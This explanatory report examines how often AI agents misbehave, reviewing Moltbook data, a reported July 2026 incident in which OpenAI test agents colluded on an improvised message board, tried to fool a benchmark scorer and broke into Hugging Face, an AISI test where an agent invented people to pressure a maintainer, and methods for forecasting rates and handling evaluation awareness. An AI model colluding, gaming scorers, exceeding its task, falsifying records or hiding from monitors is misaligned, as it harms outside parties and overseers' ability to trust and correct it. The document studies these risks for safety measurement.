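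Ayan (2026), in *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, found that 62.8% of 2.19 million posts on the social network were not written for a reader, which partly explains why so many went unanswered. Nearly all of these were short lines of code that claimed units of a cryptocurrency. Only 28% of all posts received a comment, but the share was 61.3% among posts in ordinary language. The 28% figure is therefore a misleading measure of how often agents ignore each other.

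Spam also distorts the comment data. De Marzo and colleagues found about half of their stored comments on 0.8% of posts, which spam accounts had flooded. After they removed those posts, only 13% of discussions with at least 25 comments consisted entirely of direct replies to the post. Longer exchanges occurred but were shallow, with a typical maximum depth of three.

### Who was posting

A few accounts can largely determine a platform-wide result. Zhang and colleagues report that attack posts scored an average of 309 points, compared with 51 for other posts, and conclude that the site rewards attacks. Their four highest-scoring examples total 2.8 million points. Even if all 15,915 attacks they detected were posts, their combined score at that average would be only 4.9 million, and the four examples would account for more than half of it, assuming the detector counted them.

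Three of the four posts came from accounts that also appear in *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), by Li. Li found that four accounts had written 32% of the comments in the early data, nearly all on one day. The accounts often commented on the same post within seconds of one another, which Li takes as evidence of a single operator. Votes were also easy to fake, as another post on the site contained working code for sending 50 at once. The posts' high scores may therefore reflect one person's campaign more than the preferences of thousands of agents.

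Li also tried to estimate how many accounts acted without human steering. OpenClaw agents wake up on a schedule, such as every four hours, so regular posting suggests that nobody is prompting them. Li measured regularity by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by the average gap. An account that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. Among the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li counts as autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1, which Li counts as human-influenced. Li could not classify the other 82% of all accounts, which had fewer than five posts.

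This test can miss agents that nobody is steering. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours without human help and posts with probability p each time, depending on what it finds. Its score is then

√(1 − p)

An agent that posts at half of its wake-ups scores 0.71, which is too high to count as autonomous. To count, it would have to post at more than three quarters of them. The test can also wrongly classify an agent as autonomous when a person schedules its prompts at regular intervals.

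Li had no accounts of known status to check the method against, and instead used a shutdown after which owners had to log their agents in again. Irregular accounts made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours after the restart, compared with 36.9% overall. Li says this is because human operators returned first. But elsewhere Li says the share of regular accounts was high in the days after the restart because those accounts resumed before the human operators did. These explanations conflict, so the 15.3% is best read as the share of accounts with very regular timing.

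De Marzo and colleagues argue that there was far too much activity for people to have controlled each interaction. That is probably true, but simple scripts can also post in bulk without a language model making any decisions. 10a Labs recorded spam campaigns that peaked at about 5,000 posts a minute. *Let There Be Claws* (2026), a study of the site's social network, concludes that how much of the activity came from human prompting and how much from the agents cannot be determined from public traces alone.

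### Which faults can be corrected

Researchers can remove content that does not belong in the denominator, as Ayan did. If the 10a Labs sample contained the same share of cryptocurrency posts as Ayan's data, and none of them was malicious, excluding them would raise the malicious share from 1.5% to 4%. The real correction is unknown, partly because the sample is incomplete. It has 228,684 posts from 17 days, while Ayan counted 371,221 on 9 February alone. Using a fuller collection, which now exists, would fix that problem and show whether the rate changed after the launch. By October, the number of weekly active accounts had fallen to less than a tenth of its peak.

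Classification errors can also be corrected if somebody checks a random sample by hand to measure how often the classifier is wrong. The earlier formula for a monitor's flags can then be solved for the true share of harmful posts. If 18.3% of posts were flagged by a classifier that catches 90% of harmful posts and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, the true share would be about 10%.

Concentration is harder to correct for. Counting each account once would stop a prolific spammer from dominating the result, but one person can own many accounts. About 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million agents registered early on, according to the security firm Wiz, as cited by Li. The owner would be the natural unit of observation, but outsiders can only guess which accounts belong together, for example from matching names, timing or text. Zhang and colleagues found such signs in 13.7% of accounts, including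 136 that had posted the same line of cryptocurrency code 2,411 times in total.

A comparison with people would show which findings are specific to agents. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), a study of how Moltbook accounts describe their identity, calls the lack of one its most important gap. *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such a comparison can matter. Training a language model on Moltbook posts lowered its score on a test of truthfulness from 37% to 19%, but training on the same amount of text from Reddit lowered it to 21%, so most of the drop had little to do with AI agents.

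Analysis of the public posts cannot reveal which model wrote them or what its owner had told it to do. *Behind the Prompt* (2026), which studies Moltbook's first twelve days, notes that the agents' system prompts are hidden from outside observers. If an agent posts a scam, the cause could be an instruction from its owner, something it read on the site or a tendency of the model, and each would need a different remedy. Owners and model providers could supply some of the missing records, along with evidence of what agents did after reading a post.

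Even complete records from Moltbook would not show how agents behave in a workplace, because researchers can reweight a sample to match another population only if the sample contains the situations that matter there. Agents on Moltbook have no insurance claims to process and no manager waiting for results, and their owners sent them there. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, coordinated on unsanctioned message boards in July 2026 while they were supposed to be doing other work.

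Shapira and colleagues therefore knew the conditions their agents worked under but have no rate, while the Moltbook studies report rates for agents whose conditions are unknown. The two sets of results cannot be combined to estimate what share of posts would take over an agent that read them, because nobody has measured how often an agent obeys a stranger's post on Moltbook. Multiplying the 1.5% of posts that were malicious by the 50% of attempts in which Ash obeyed a planted instruction gives about 0.7%, but Ash was following a document that it had helped to write and had saved in its own memory, at the request of someone it knew.

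## The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, several hundred AI agents that OpenAI was testing worked together to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone. In most of the collusion experiments, researchers gave agents a private channel or rewarded them for colluding, but in this case nobody was testing whether the agents would cooperate.

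Two accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's own investigation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems.

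### How the agents came to cooperate

On 7 July, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents to measure how good its models were at hacking. It tested them on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof.

Many of the tasks were impossible as set. Agents stuck on them looked for other ways to pass, and some noticed traces of other agents in a shared software store. On the evening of 8 July, one agent left a request for help there. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

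Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without doing the task. Wijk and colleagues believe the agents could have submitted these flags and received a perfect score. But some agents had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. The agents spent most of their effort over the following days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI's version of ExploitGym did not include.

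The attack grew out of that project. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face login details on the internet, and the next day it read data on the company's servers. The agents hoped to find clues there about the scorer. Hundreds of them dropped other work to help, and about 700 took part in all. Many noted in their reasoning that this was outside their task. One concluded, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

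The incident is a stronger existence proof than anything in the collusion experiments. The agents built their own channel and coordinated on a large scale, with real consequences for a company that had no part in the test. The incident supports the third claim on the earlier ladder of claims about covert collusion, that agents collude unprompted. It supports the fourth, that they do so in deployment, only if a company's internal testing counts as deployment. It's also debatable how covert the collusion was. The agents often tried to get round automated checks, but Wijk and colleagues found only rare, weak signs that they tried to hide from people.

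### What share of the agents took part

OpenAI withheld the exact number of agents it launched. "Tens of thousands" could mean 20,000 or 90,000, so any rate based on that total is a range. Other rates use the agents on the message board as the total:

| What the agents did | Number | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took part in the message board | About 1,200 | All agents launched, 20,000 to 90,000 | 1.3% to 6% |
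| Joined the attack | About 700 | All agents launched, 20,000 to 90,000 | 0.8% to 3.5% |
| Joined the attack | About 700 | About 1,200 agents that took part in the board | 58% |
| Joined the attack | More than 480 | 533 agents already active on the board | More than 90% |

A small percentage of the agents in this incident reached the board, but nearly all of those present when the attack began took part in it. The first rate is useful to someone about to launch another batch of agents who wants to know how many are likely to end up on such a board. The second is useful to someone who has just discovered a board full of agents, sees an attack beginning and wants to know how many will join.

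The 533 are the agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack started. Of the other 667 or so, only about a third joined. Many of them probably had little chance to join because they had stopped running before the attack began or arrived as it was ending. Some of the 533 may have taken part only briefly.

Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The 533 had therefore selected themselves for a willingness to break rules, so it doesn't follow that nine in ten agents in general would join an attack if shown the board. To measure the board's effect, a researcher would have to give randomly chosen agents access to it and compare them with agents that had none.

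An agent's task had a large influence on whether it reached the board. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198. An unsolved task was thus about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

Suppose that OpenAI spread its agents evenly over the tasks, and that 93% of the agents on the board had unsolved tasks. Then 6% to 25% of agents with unsolved tasks took part in the board, compared with 0.1% to 0.5% of the rest. The overall range of 1.3% to 6% is an average across these two groups, and it would change if OpenAI removed the broken tasks.

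OpenAI also gave the agents different limits on how much they could reason, some far above what its customers can buy. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI found that agents with higher limits were more likely to take part in the board. A batch of agents with the same tasks and lower limits would probably have produced a lower rate.

### Why 700 agents may count as one observation

The 533 agents shared a message board, a benchmark and a mistaken belief about the scorer, and nearly all of them ran on the same model. Their effective sample size is therefore probably close to one, which would make the margin of error on a share of 90% much larger than the 2.5 percentage points or so it would be if they had decided independently.

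The course of the attack shows this dependence. About 20% of the agents on the board were involved until one agent confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. The share then rose rapidly to more than 90%. If that agent had failed, or had run out of time a day earlier, there might have been no attack for the others to join. A repeat of the whole test could plausibly end with 700 attackers or with none, and the 2.5-point margin does not reflect that variation.

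A few agents also steered many others. One, which called itself PHASEONE[big], sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active, and agents that received them often passed parts of the work on. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received an assignment that traced back to PHASEONE[big]. Direct orders only partly explain the agents' behaviour, though. Among 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour, an automated analysis found that 25 were following an assignment or a division of labour, while 97 were seeking information about the scorer or access to it.

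Counting test campaigns instead of agents shows more accurately how little one event can establish about frequency. If OpenAI had run ten campaigns like this one and only one had led to an attack on an outside company, the 95% confidence interval for the rate per campaign would run from 0.25% to 45%. With one attack in 100 campaigns, it would run from 0.025% to about 5%. Both intervals assume that somebody chose the campaigns before knowing their outcomes, but people are discussing this one because of its outcome.

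There is more evidence about how often agents set up message boards than about how often they attack companies. OpenAI's agents had been leaving one another notes in the same software store since 12 May, when an agent in training asked whether anyone had a missing file. OpenAI rebuilt the store in early July and cleared the notes without realising their significance. Within about a day of testing resuming, agents set up two new boards, and the agent that set up the larger one did not know about the other.

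These repeated appearances suggest that boards form fairly readily under OpenAI's conditions. The appearances aren't independent, however. OpenAI trained the model that drove the attack while the earlier board existed, and found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for using improvised channels. Later boards may therefore have formed partly because earlier ones had succeeded.

### How unusual the conditions were

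Several conditions set this test apart from the ordinary use of AI agents:

- Many tasks could not be solved as intended. ExploitGym's authors estimate the share at 30–40%, according to Wijk and colleagues.
- An internal research model accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate, and did not intend to release it.
- OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking, and was not monitoring the agents' reasoning.
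- Tens of thousands of agents ran at the same time, some of them for days, and shared one software store.

The estimate that 30–40% of tasks were impossible is higher than the 22% that no OpenAI model had ever solved. This may be because models sometimes obtained the right flag by an unintended route, which would count as solving an impossible task.

The research model's 95% share of the attackers doesn't establish that it was more dangerous than the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, because neither account gives each model's share of all the agents launched. If 95% of those agents ran on the research model, one would expect the same share among the attackers. The models may have differed once their agents had found the board. Of the 1,196 transcripts that OpenAI selected for board use, 122 came from Sol. If Sol supplied 5% of the 700 attackers, roughly three in ten of its agents on the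 board joined the attack, compared with six in ten for the research model.

OpenAI describes the incident as an "outlier scenario" that arose from a rare combination of impossible tasks, great persistence and messages from other agents. After the incident, it built a test to measure how often models compromise infrastructure while attempting ExploitGym, and found that the rate can fall by a factor of more than 100 when agents run with the software and instructions that surround ChatGPT. The technical report, which describes the same comparison for the coding product Codex, calls the experiments preliminary.

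This is useful evidence that customers face a lower risk than the July test would suggest, but it doesn't show how low that risk is. A hundredfold reduction could take the rate from 50% to 0.5%, or from 1% to 0.01%. Customers also run far more agents than OpenAI's testers do, and a hundred times as many agents at a hundredth of the rate would cause the same number of incidents. But few customers set their agents ExploitGym tasks, so the rate in ordinary use may be much lower still.

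Whether the scenario was an outlier depends on which uses of AI it is compared with. Almost everything about it was unusual compared with a customer asking for help with a spreadsheet, but its parts were fairly common at a company that trains and tests frontier models. OpenAI acknowledges that faults in its infrastructure make it hard to ensure that every training task can be solved as intended. Both the first attempt to misuse the software store and the first note in it came from agents whose tasks depended on files they could not reach. Testers also routinely switch off safeguards to find out what a model can do. Nobody has published a figure for how often all these conditions occur together.

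OpenAI also found that agents used improvised channels "in rare cases" during training. It reviewed millions of training and test runs, so a rate as low as one in a thousand would still mean thousands of cases. The more serious kinds of unauthorised communication became more frequent over one training run, so even a precise rate measured early in that run would have been too low by the end.

### What the investigators could not establish

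OpenAI chose the dates that Wijk and colleagues would cover and agreed seven questions with them. Those questions did not include whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Several researchers told the investigators that the models involved had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May. The investigators add that people have reported similar boards among other companies' agents. These reports suggest a pattern but do not show how common it is.

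OpenAI found the main set of transcripts by searching for the board's address, so the set contained only agents that had used the board. It is well suited to reconstructing the attack, but it can't show why some agents took part and others did not, because it leaves out the tens of thousands that never found the board. For example, 97 of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour were interested in the scorer. If 97% of the agents that never found the board were also interested in the scorer, that interest would not explain who joined.

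The counts also depended on how OpenAI chose the records. It first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of intrusion. A later check traced only about a quarter of the messages about the attack to agents in that set. The investigators went back to OpenAI twice and eventually received data that they estimated covered a little over 90% of agents' activity on the board.

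The three investigators had far too much text to read in six days, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made errors that they did not notice for some time, including one that left a large amount of data out of an early chart. They also found that it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. About 7% of the transcripts contained records that agents had falsified. All the examples the investigators found were small tests, but more careful falsification would have been harder to detect.

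The available evidence limits any estimate of how often this could happen again. Most of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because something outside their control shut them down. The figure of 700 therefore counts only the agents that had joined before this unexplained interruption, and nobody knows how much further the attack would have gone. The investigators also had no access to the research model, which OpenAI deactivated after the incident, so they could not rerun the test to see whether another board and attack would follow. Outsiders can't recreate the test with other models either, because OpenAI did not disclose the exact prompt, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

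The records also don't show what the same agents would have done without a board. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group achieved things that no single agent of similar ability could have, partly because some agents sacrificed their own chances to gather information for the rest. But on 13 May, long before the group attack, an agent working on a training task tried to use a stranger's exposed Hugging Face login. The group clearly made the attack larger, but agents may not have needed a group to start one.

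### Agents on an old German wiki

A second message board came to light in September. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts that AI agents left on a 25-year-old German-language volunteer wiki, which people had edited only 20 times in the past decade. The agents had to answer timed questions by looking things up online. Their developer had apparently meant to let them read the internet but not write to it. They found a way to write to the wiki and used it to share answers and ways around their restrictions.

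The outside researchers who found the posts infer that the agents were OpenAI's, partly because the agents said so. The agents first wrote to the wiki on 24 May and began messaging each other in large numbers on 16 June. Their activity stopped abruptly on 22 June, a day after visits from internet addresses that the researchers link to OpenAI. The researchers think OpenAI intervened, but they call their findings preliminary and had no access to the agents' reasoning.

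They believe this was a different group from the one that attacked Hugging Face. If so, the case is evidence that boards can form outside hacking tests with impossible tasks, since these agents were answering questions about public data. It does not show that agents from other companies would do the same.

As on Moltbook, a few agents could have written many of the posts. The number of agents that had the same task but never used the wiki is also unknown, so nobody can estimate the share that took part, even within a range as wide as the one for the Hugging Face incident.

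### Mythos 5 and a total of 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported a smaller incident with much better figures. On 28 July, its security team noticed suspicious data leaving a hacking test. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code, but the maintainer refused.

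AISI had run the test 122 times with seven models, and it reviewed every run. It counted 19 unauthorised actions in ten of them:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% |

The 8% reflects AISI's mix of models. If the nine Mythos 5 runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for that model would be about 11% to 35%.

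The 19 actions were probably not independent. AISI attributes most of them to a single sustained line of activity. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Without that agent, some of the other runs might have had no such actions.

AISI's conditions resembled OpenAI's. AISI had switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking and deliberately given the agents open internet access. In some runs, a faulty prompt led agents to believe that the task had no legitimate solution. The prompt does not fully explain the misbehaviour, because some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. AISI writes that it cannot yet determine how likely the behaviour is in other settings.

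The smaller AISI incident is weaker evidence about groups than the Hugging Face incident, because most of its actions were the work of one agent at a time. It is stronger evidence about rates, because AISI knows how many runs there were and checked all of them. It therefore gives a usable conditional rate for one test, while the Hugging Face incident gives a range whose upper end is four or five times its lower end.

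### Forty-four incidents in a catalogue

METR also keeps a public list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, of 44 cases in which AI agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Most of these cases involve agents working alone. In 25 of the 44, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived somebody about it. METR leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, so the list is more relevant to ordinary use than laboratory results are.

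The list's contents depend largely on how the cases were collected. METR took 18 from its own evaluations, choosing the ones that seemed most interesting from more than 100 successful attempts at cheating. Another 24 came from public documents, 21 of them from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Companies shared the remaining two anonymously.

The number of incidents is seven times as high for Anthropic's agents as for OpenAI's, but this difference is at least as likely to reflect how much each company published as how often its agents misbehave. A company that never looked for incidents, or never described them in enough detail, would appear to have none. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe cases.

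The 44 incidents also cannot be used to calculate a rate of misbehavior. They come from several companies' tests and from real use, over different periods, and nobody has counted the runs in which an agent could have misbehaved but did not. They could represent one run in a thousand or one in a hundred million.

### Why incident counts depend on detection

An incident enters the count only if somebody notices it and then reports it. Let N be the number of runs, r the rate at which incidents occur in them, d the chance that somebody detects an incident, and p the chance that a detected incident becomes public. The expected number of public incidents is

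N × r × d × p

Only r describes how the agents behave. Suppose the number of runs doubles in a year and better monitoring raises the chance of detection from 10% to 40%. Public incidents would then rise eightfold even though agents were no more likely to misbehave. The count could also fall while agents behaved worse, if companies published less or agents got better at hiding what they did.

The Hugging Face case shows how low d can be. A team at OpenAI noticed message-board activity in late May. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using an improvised board, and they decided the test did not need to stop. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July, about a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed a break-in. If the agents had only cheated on their test, the public might never have learned about the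 board. Incidents that hurt somebody outside the company are therefore more likely to be detected, and a list of known cases will make the typical incident look more harmful than it is.

The other cases also came to light partly by luck. The wiki happened to keep old versions of its pages, so researchers could recover most of the posts after a moderator had deleted them. AISI's alert came from general security monitoring, not from a system built to watch the test. In each case, people then searched the records and found much more than the first sign had suggested.

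OpenAI now requires monitoring of the agents' reasoning in all tool-using training and testing with models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that its current monitors would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. AISI is re-examining past tests for behaviour it may have missed. Both changes are likely to increase the number of known incidents whether or not agents behave worse, which will make trends hard to interpret.

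The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and open the worst to independent investigation. METR also wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved. Repeated runs could show whether given conditions produce a board once in two attempts or once in two hundred. To turn an incident count into a rate, companies would also have to record how many runs they monitored and what share of known incidents their monitors catch.

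## Estimating how often a behaviour will occur before release

Incidents can be counted only after the harm has occurred, but a company deciding whether to release a model needs an estimate beforehand. OpenAI has made the fullest attempt at one, though for single models and not for groups. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes a method that replays real conversations using an unreleased model.

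### How deployment simulation works

The researchers draw a random sample of messages that users sent to the current model. They keep each conversation only up to that message and have the new model write the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded. Another language model, with fixed instructions, then grades every reply for each known kind. The share of replies it flags for each kind is the forecast for that kind. After release, the researchers grade a sample of the new model's real replies in the same way and compare the results with the forecasts.

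Random sampling deals with the weighting problem that the laboratory experiments leave open, because situations enter the sample in proportion to how often users create them. Researchers don't have to list the conditions or guess how common each one is.

The forecasts apply only to the population sampled. Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out enterprise customers, the coding product Codex, conversations with file attachments, and traffic from the API, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own software. They tracked 20 kinds of behaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the others concern dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results.

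### How accurate the forecasts were

In 13 cases over three releases, the real rate of a type of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%). OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave, predicted it in 7 (54%).

The methods differ on five cases, two about help with violent crimes and three about extremism. The usual test recorded no extremism failures for any model, so it predicted no change each time, which the researchers counted as wrong. If extremism were excluded, the simulation would lead by 9 to 7 out of ten. Still, a test that never records a failure can't track a rate that rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies between two models.

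The simulation also forecasts the rate itself. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error was a factor of 1.5, so a forecast for a behaviour with a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically be about 7 or 15. Some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were much further out:

| Behaviour, per 100,000 replies | Previous model's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
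|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Help with violent crimes | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do a sum and behaves as though it had searched for information. This behaviour occurred 21 times as often as forecast. The previous model's rate would have been a much more accurate forecast.

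Overall, the simulation did not clearly outperform that simple assumption. It was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score, which measures how improbable each forecast made the observed count, was slightly worse. It did better on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but on only 3 of the other 9. Nobody knows before a release which behaviours will change that much.

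Williams and colleagues registered the first set of these forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. They registered the second set on 20 April, after the release and after improving the simulation, but before looking at the results. The first set did not reliably beat either the previous model's rates or the usual test. The second set beat the usual test by a margin that chance would produce about 5% of the time, but the researchers do not treat this as confirmation because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the results.

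To find the cause of the errors, they also ran GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations. This splits each error into two factors:

forecast / real rate = (rate on old conversations / rate on new conversations) × (rate on new conversations / real rate)

Both rates in the first factor come from simulations of the new model, so that factor reflects changes in what users ask. The second factor reflects flaws in the simulation, since a perfect simulation would reproduce the real rate, and it caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst estimate would have been off by about 2.5 times. This result is encouraging for chat, where engineers can copy the real system closely.

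OpenAI now uses the method routinely but has found it harder to keep checking its forecasts after release. OpenAI reports in its GPT-5.6 system card that it could not fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation too much in the meantime.

### Simulating a coding agent

An agent's next turn can include hundreds of actions, each depending on files and services that may have changed since the original session. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used a second language model to simulate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI staff.

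A judge model then compared real and simulated sessions to identify which were real. At first it picked the simulated session only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, when the stand-in had access to the original session, a copy of the code from the same date, past tool results and read-only network services.

Some evidence suggests that such forecasts work. OpenAI's simulation predicted that seriously unwanted actions would be more common with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5, and monitoring of real internal use showed increases of similar size. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks in which GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour (0.063%) and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 (0.135%). OpenAI warns that these rates are a better guide to risk inside the company than among customers, who use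 the models differently.

### Whether the model knows it is being tested

Evaluation awareness can spoil a rate however many runs a tester performs. Let a be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, r₁ its rate of misbehaviour in those runs and r₂ its rate in the rest. Then

measured rate = a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₂

If the model behaves in real use as it does in tests it doesn't recognise, only r₂, its rate of misbehaviour in those tests, matters after release. A model that recognises half its tests and never misbehaves in those will have a measured rate that is half its real rate. If it recognises every test, the measured rate contains no information about r₂. The measured rate can also be too high, because a model that thinks nothing is real may be careless.

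Williams and colleagues compared real conversations, simulated ones and ordinary tests, all with GPT-5.2. One of the ordinary tests concerned collusion between sub-agents, helpers that work under a main agent:

| Sign of evaluation awareness | Real use | Simulation | Alignment tests, by group | Sub-agent collusion test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, when asked, judged the transcript to be a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99.99% to 100% | 100% |
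| The model's reasoning stated that it was being evaluated | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 27% | 14% |
| The model's reasoning discussed grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 62% to 76% | 31% |

The first row measures whether the model can spot a test when asked, not whether it notices one unprompted. The judgements seemed to rest mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. All 306 transcripts of the collusion test were recognisable as a test, so a low rate of collusion would have been weak evidence about real use.

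The simulation of coding agents is easier to recognise as a test. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from a mixture of models. OpenAI removed every task in which Astra or GPT-5.6 Sol had voiced such awareness, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This check cannot exclude tasks in which a model kept its awareness out of its written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling what it writes there.

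The problem was bigger in tests by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, where Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long it could reason. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour under those conditions were not substantial evidence either way.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Outsiders cannot sample OpenAI's private traffic. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) instead used about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection that volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024. They regenerated the last reply in each conversation with each of five OpenAI models. The rates of misaligned behaviour in the new replies were typically within a factor of three of the rates in OpenAI's real traffic, and 95% were within a factor of about eleven.

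The method's errors were about 37 times larger for the six behaviours most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools, than for the rest. Most WildChat conversations are short and involve no tools. Sheahan and Carroll conclude that outside evaluators need public records of agents doing long tasks.

### What a clean record can rule out

These forecasts work only for behaviour common enough to appear in the sample. For rarer behaviour, a tester usually sees no failures and wants to know how high the true rate could still be.

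Suppose each run fails with probability r, independently of the others. The chance of no failure in n runs is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of r at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05, which is −2.996. When r is small, ln(1 − r) is very nearly −r, so

r ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. (A two-sided interval, which also allows for error in the other direction, gives about 3.7/n.)

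| Independent runs without a failure | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 44, as with five of the models in AISI's hacking test | About 7% |
| 384, as in the test of rules for confidential files | 0.8% |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

Whether 300,000 runs are practical depends on the scenario. At the price of the confidential-file episodes, they would cost about $170. Anthropic's conflicts over programming languages last four hours each, so 300,000 of them would take 137 years if run one after another.

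The upper bound on the failure rate assumes that runs are independent. Agents in the same group are not independent, so each group counts as one run. Twenty runs of fifty agents with no observed failures limit the rate per run to about 14%, even though they involve 1,000 agents. The bound also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If it catches only a share d of them, the bound for n runs rises to about 3/(n × d), so a grader that misses half the failures doubles the bound.

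Finding a new kind of misbehaviour takes more data than bounding the rate of a known one. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would detect any behaviour that appeared at least ten times. In the roughly 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4, a behaviour would need a rate of about 3 in 100,000 to be almost certain of appearing that often, which is nearly seven times the rate that the rule of three gives.

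### Extrapolating from the most dangerous queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) learn more from tests with no failures by measuring how close the model came to failing. A model that refuses a request in one test may comply once in a thousand attempts. They call the probability that it complies the query's elicitation probability, p. Much of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few queries with the highest p, so they study how the maximum p grows as the number of queries rises.

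They first convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. For many distributions, the statistics of extreme values implies a simple pattern among the highest scores: the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. If S(ψ) is that share, then

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

where a is negative. The score that one query in n exceeds is the one where S = 1/n. Solving for it, and converting back to a probability, gives

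ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

Q(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n)))

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in a small test, then extend the line to the size of the deployment. On this line, −ln Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. For example, if one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%, then −ln Q falls from 9.21 to 6.91, a factor of 0.75. Two more tenfold increases in n bring it to 3.89, so the worst of 100,000 queries should elicit the behaviour about 2% of the time. A tester who had sent each of 1,000 queries once might well have seen no failure.

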